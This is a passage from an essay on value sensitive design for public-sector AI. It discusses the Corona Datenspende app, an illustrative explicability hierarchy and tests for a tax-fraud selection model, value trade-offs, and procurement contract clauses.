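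Finally, the method covers the system's whole life. Designers analyse the context, identify the values, formulate requirements, and then build and test prototypes. They continue testing after launch, and if the system has an effect nobody foresaw, they repeat all four phases.

They describe the accountable person as someone who understands how the system works and is therefore responsible for it. That detail needs correcting, because an agency could then escape responsibility by buying a model that none of its staff understood. The agency should have to name someone who answers for the model whether or not its staff understand it, and give that person the means to find out what went wrong.

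### The Corona Datenspende app

Umbrello and van de Poel try out their approach on Corona Datenspende ("corona data donation"), an app that the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's disease control agency, introduced in April 2020. The app did not trace contacts, although they call it a contact tracing app. According to the OECD's *Corona Datenspende (Corona Data Donation)*, people used it to share their age, weight and postcode, along with fitness tracker data such as heart rate and sleep. Researchers looked for signs of fever in donors' resting heart rates and step counts, and used these signs to estimate how COVID-19 was spreading, according to the Corona Data Donation Project's *Current Fever Curve and Nowcast for Germany*.

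The mistake matters because contact tracing apps and data donation apps need different explanations. Someone who gets a contact tracing alert to isolate wants to know why. The Robert Koch Institute said it would use donated data only for research, so a donor mainly needed to understand, before agreeing, what would happen to her data. Several of the risks that Umbrello and van de Poel discuss, such as people switching off their phones to hide contacts, apply to contact tracing apps instead.

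They work out a hierarchy only for non-maleficence, which they translate into requirements through the principles on privacy and fairness. For explicability, they suggest in passing that the fairness principle could lead to openness about how an operator collects, uses, stores and destroys data.

The real app had faults that designers are unlikely to find without testing the finished product. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, found that anyone who knew a donor's pseudonym could view and tamper with its link to a fitness tracker, and that the app's consent process did not meet the GDPR's requirements. These faults are not evidence against Umbrello and van de Poel's method, because they applied it to the app only after its release. They advise against skipping trials even in an emergency, and suggest starting with mock-ups and very small groups, much as researchers do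 with a new drug.

### A hierarchy for explicability

In Umbrello and van de Poel's other example, an imaginary tax department trains a neural network to pick out tax returns that officials should check for fraud. The training data includes details such as the tax owed, the exemptions claimed, past suspicions, age, sex and address. Umbrello and van de Poel use the example to discuss bias, which the network can learn even after the department has removed ethnicity and stand-ins for it such as postcodes.

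They do not derive requirements for explicability from this example, but it suits the purpose well. The hierarchy below and its numbers are invented for illustration. The value is explicability, and the general norm is that everyone who has to deal with a selection gets a usable explanation and knows who answers for it. The table specifies this norm for three audiences.

| Audience | Norm | Requirement | Test |
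|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer | She can tell which data counted against her and dispute them | A letter that lists those data, their sources and the office that corrects mistakes | 80 of 100 readers name the data that counted and the office |
| Official | He can recognise a selection that rests on a mistake and drop it | A file that shows the data beside the original documents, and the authority to drop a selection | Officials find 40 of 50 planted errors and wrongly drop no more than 5 of 50 sound selections |
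| Auditor | She can find errors that affect many people and learn who must correct them | A log of every selection, with the data, the model version and the official's decision, and permission to run invented returns | She reconstructs 95 of 100 past selections and picks out the one copy of the model in ten that someone has biased |

For the taxpayer's test, the department would show a sample letter to 100 people who resemble its taxpayers, not its own staff. A letter that only 70% of taxpayers would understand has about a 2% chance of passing, compared with about 93% for a letter that 85% would understand. The letter should also make clear that the model only picks returns for checking and has not found that anyone cheated.

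Readers could pass this test even if the letter was false, as long as it was clear. The department therefore also has to check its letters against the model by changing the data a letter names and running the return again.

The official's test includes sound selections because an official who dropped everything would find all 50 errors. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a similar test for a program that checks explanations against the law. They took 50 appeal cases about California's food aid and made a contradictory version of each by reversing the decision and keeping the explanation. In one case, a county had stopped a man's benefits because his income was over the limit. The altered version gave the same explanation for paying him. The program judged about 98% of the explanations correctly, but it was less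 reliable at identifying which rule a faulty explanation had broken.

A reversed decision is easy to spot, so the tax department should plant errors that its officials will meet in real cases, such as a misplaced decimal point or another person's income in the file. A program like Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's would miss some of these, because an explanation can fit the law perfectly and still rest on a false figure.

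Several of the requirements in the table have little to do with the model. For example, the department's rules determine whether an official may drop a selection. Without that authority, he would be in the same position as the Australian aged-care assessors, however good his file was.

### When requirements conflict

Van de Poel's slides include the case of Kathryn, an American who could not get opioids because software called NarxCare rated her as likely to misuse them. The rating was probably due to medicine for her pets. A better explanation might have exposed the mistake, but van de Poel points out that making AI more explainable can intrude on people's privacy.

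One way to settle such a conflict is to score each design on both values, multiply the scores by weights and add them up. Van de Poel gives an example in which privacy has a weight of 3 and explainability a weight of 2:

| Design | Privacy | Explainability | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 17 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 16 |

Design A wins, although it explains almost nothing. If both values had a weight of 3, C would win with 21 points to 18 for each of the others. If the designers required a score of at least 3 on each value, only B would qualify, and B has the lowest total in the table. Van de Poel warns that such calculations look objective but depend on arbitrary choices, such as the scale.

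Since explicability is a constraint, the tax department should start with minimums and make trade-offs only among the designs that meet them. Suppose it compares three models, each of which would select 10,000 returns a year, and that the letters for all three pass the readers' test:

- With an opaque network, 6,000 checks would find unpaid tax, but officials find only 28 of the 50 planted errors.
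- With a points score based on twenty facts, 5,500 checks would find unpaid tax, and officials find 41 errors.
- With a points score based on five facts, 5,000 checks would find unpaid tax, and officials find 46 errors.

The network fails the test, but both scores meet the minimum, so the department could defend choosing either one. With the longer score, it would catch 500 more people who owe tax and check 500 fewer honest people, but officials would notice more mistakes using the shorter one.

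A minimum can also produce odd results. If officials had found 39 errors with the network, the department would give up at least 500 successful checks a year because of one planted error. The department would still do better to improve the case files or train the officials and then repeat the test with new errors than to lower the minimum after seeing the result. Cheon, who lets weightier duties override explicability, might accept the network, but the duties involved in an ordinary tax check are less weighty than those in a diagnosis or an emergency.

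Designers can sometimes resolve a conflict by rethinking what a value requires. The auditor needs to know taxpayers' ethnicity to find out whether the model selects one ethnic group too often, but the department has good reason not to record it. If privacy means secrecy, the auditor cannot have this information. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024), a handbook chapter, describes two other ways to understand privacy. If it means control over one's own data, the auditor can ask a sample of taxpayers for their consent. If it means that information should stay in the setting where people expect it to be, the auditor can store the answers where the department never sees them. The danger is that designers may redefine a value until nothing violates it.

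If explaining decisions conflicts with preventing fraud, the system may need a new design. People who know which factors the model uses can adjust their returns. A letter that arrives after the department has opened a check comes too late for recipients to change that year's return, but they could use what they learn the following year. The department could therefore select some returns at random, since no one can avoid a random check by changing an entry. It could also use these checks to measure how much unpaid tax the model misses. The auditor could see the full list of factors at any time.

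If no design meets the minimums, the department should go on choosing returns by hand or at random. At van de Poel's 2018 lecture, someone asked whether designers who care about animal welfare should be designing battery cages at all. Van de Poel agreed the question was morally important but said the method did not cover it. Treating explicability as a constraint fills part of this gap by ruling out a tax model that officials and taxpayers cannot understand well enough, but it doesn't settle whether a model they can understand is worth having.

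### Who chooses the values

Critics of value sensitive design ask who decides which values count. Van de Poel's slides consider five answers and find each of them inadequate alone:

- Designers have biases and blind spots.
- The people a system affects may disagree with each other or overlook something important.
- Philosophers do not agree on a moral theory.
- Official lists, such as the one from the EU's expert group, are too general.
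- An AI system that asked people about their values would need some way of telling which answers mattered morally.

Van de Poel suggests combining these sources. For the tax model, an official list could supply explicability as a value, and taxpayers could supply the questions they want a letter to answer. Not everything people want has moral weight. A tax cheat's wish to know how to escape a check gives the department no reason to tell him.

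Combining sources does not make everyone equally powerful, and van de Poel concedes that a negotiated compromise may suit the strongest parties and neglect marginalized people. Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, add that people with little influence are rarely present at the start of a project, and that many systems have no clear start. Opioid risk scores, for example, grew out of simpler systems for keeping patient records. Pozzi and Tacq therefore want designers to keep questioning a system's values while it is in use, and people without formal power over it to have tools of their own.

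Their example is Turkopticon, which outside designers built for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks. It adds workers' reviews to the site so others can decide whether a task is worth accepting. An advice charity could do something similar for taxpayers, without the department's permission, by collecting their letters and publishing the patterns it found.

When people disagree about values, they can use the hierarchy to find out where they disagree. Suppose fraud investigators and a taxpayers' association agree that people should learn which data counted against them, but the investigators want to send the letter after the check and the association wants it sent before. They can then argue about the timing, which is easier to settle than whether the department should be transparent. They may also agree on a requirement for different reasons. The association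 may want the letter to list its data sources so that people can correct mistakes, while the investigators may want this because corrections save them pointless checks.

### Putting the requirements in a contract

Public bodies buy much of their AI from companies. If a contract does not specify how people will understand and control a system, the supplier decides. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, want buyers to state what a system must explain, to whom and at what stage, and to turn each principle into a requirement and then into a clause. They distinguish three kinds of clause, which fit the tax model well:

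- A mandatory requirement is a minimum for every bidder, such as officials finding 40 of the 50 planted errors.
- An evaluation criterion gives credit for doing better, so a bidder whose system helps officials find 46 errors would score higher.
- An acceptance condition specifies how the buyer will check the system before using it, for example by having officials work through realistic cases.

Abbasi and colleagues have not yet tested their proposal on a real purchase. They recognise that a supplier can provide a control that works in principle but not in practice. For instance, an official may have a button for overriding the model but too little time to read the file before pressing it. The planted-error test should therefore give officials no more time per case than they have on a normal day.

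Suppliers can also meet disclosure requirements formally without giving useful information. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks companies to fill in a fact sheet with 23 open questions about the AI they sell. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed fact sheets and found that 21 gave no performance results. Others gave results too vague to interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". When asked about performance, one company reported how much time its product saved on writing reports.

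Interviews with suppliers and officials help explain these gaps. Some suppliers saw the fact sheet as advertising, and some feared that competitors would use public records laws to obtain anything more detailed. Others had built their products on another company's model and could not find out what data that model was trained on. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that such documents help start a conversation with a supplier, but that governments also need independent audits, pilot projects and tests.

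The tests for the tax model avoid some of these problems because they measure what people can do with the finished system. A supplier can take part without knowing how another company trained the underlying model, and can publish the results without revealing its own methods. The supplier could still prepare for the test by designing the case files to highlight the errors it expects. Someone independent should therefore write new errors each time and keep them secret until the test.

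A supplier may also update a model months after it has passed its tests. For AI in public spaces, *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) sets minimum contract terms, including an update schedule, logs of the system's outputs, and conditions under which the city will pause the system or restore an earlier version. *The urban right to AI* (2026) would require every contract to name the office that can pause, correct or end a system, and would let inspectors examine other suppliers whose work is important to the system. The tax department could repeat its tests every year and after each update, and stop using the model if officials found fewer than 40 errors.

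A system that passes every test may still not serve its purpose. Van de Poel (2024) acknowledges that no good methods yet exist for confirming that a design embodies the values its designers intended. People who can name the right data in a test may not dispute a mistake when they receive a real letter, perhaps because they fear the tax department. The department can check for this by rechecking a random sample of selections. If one in ten rested on wrong data but only one taxpayer in a hundred had objected, the letter would not be working, even if all 100 test readers had understood it.
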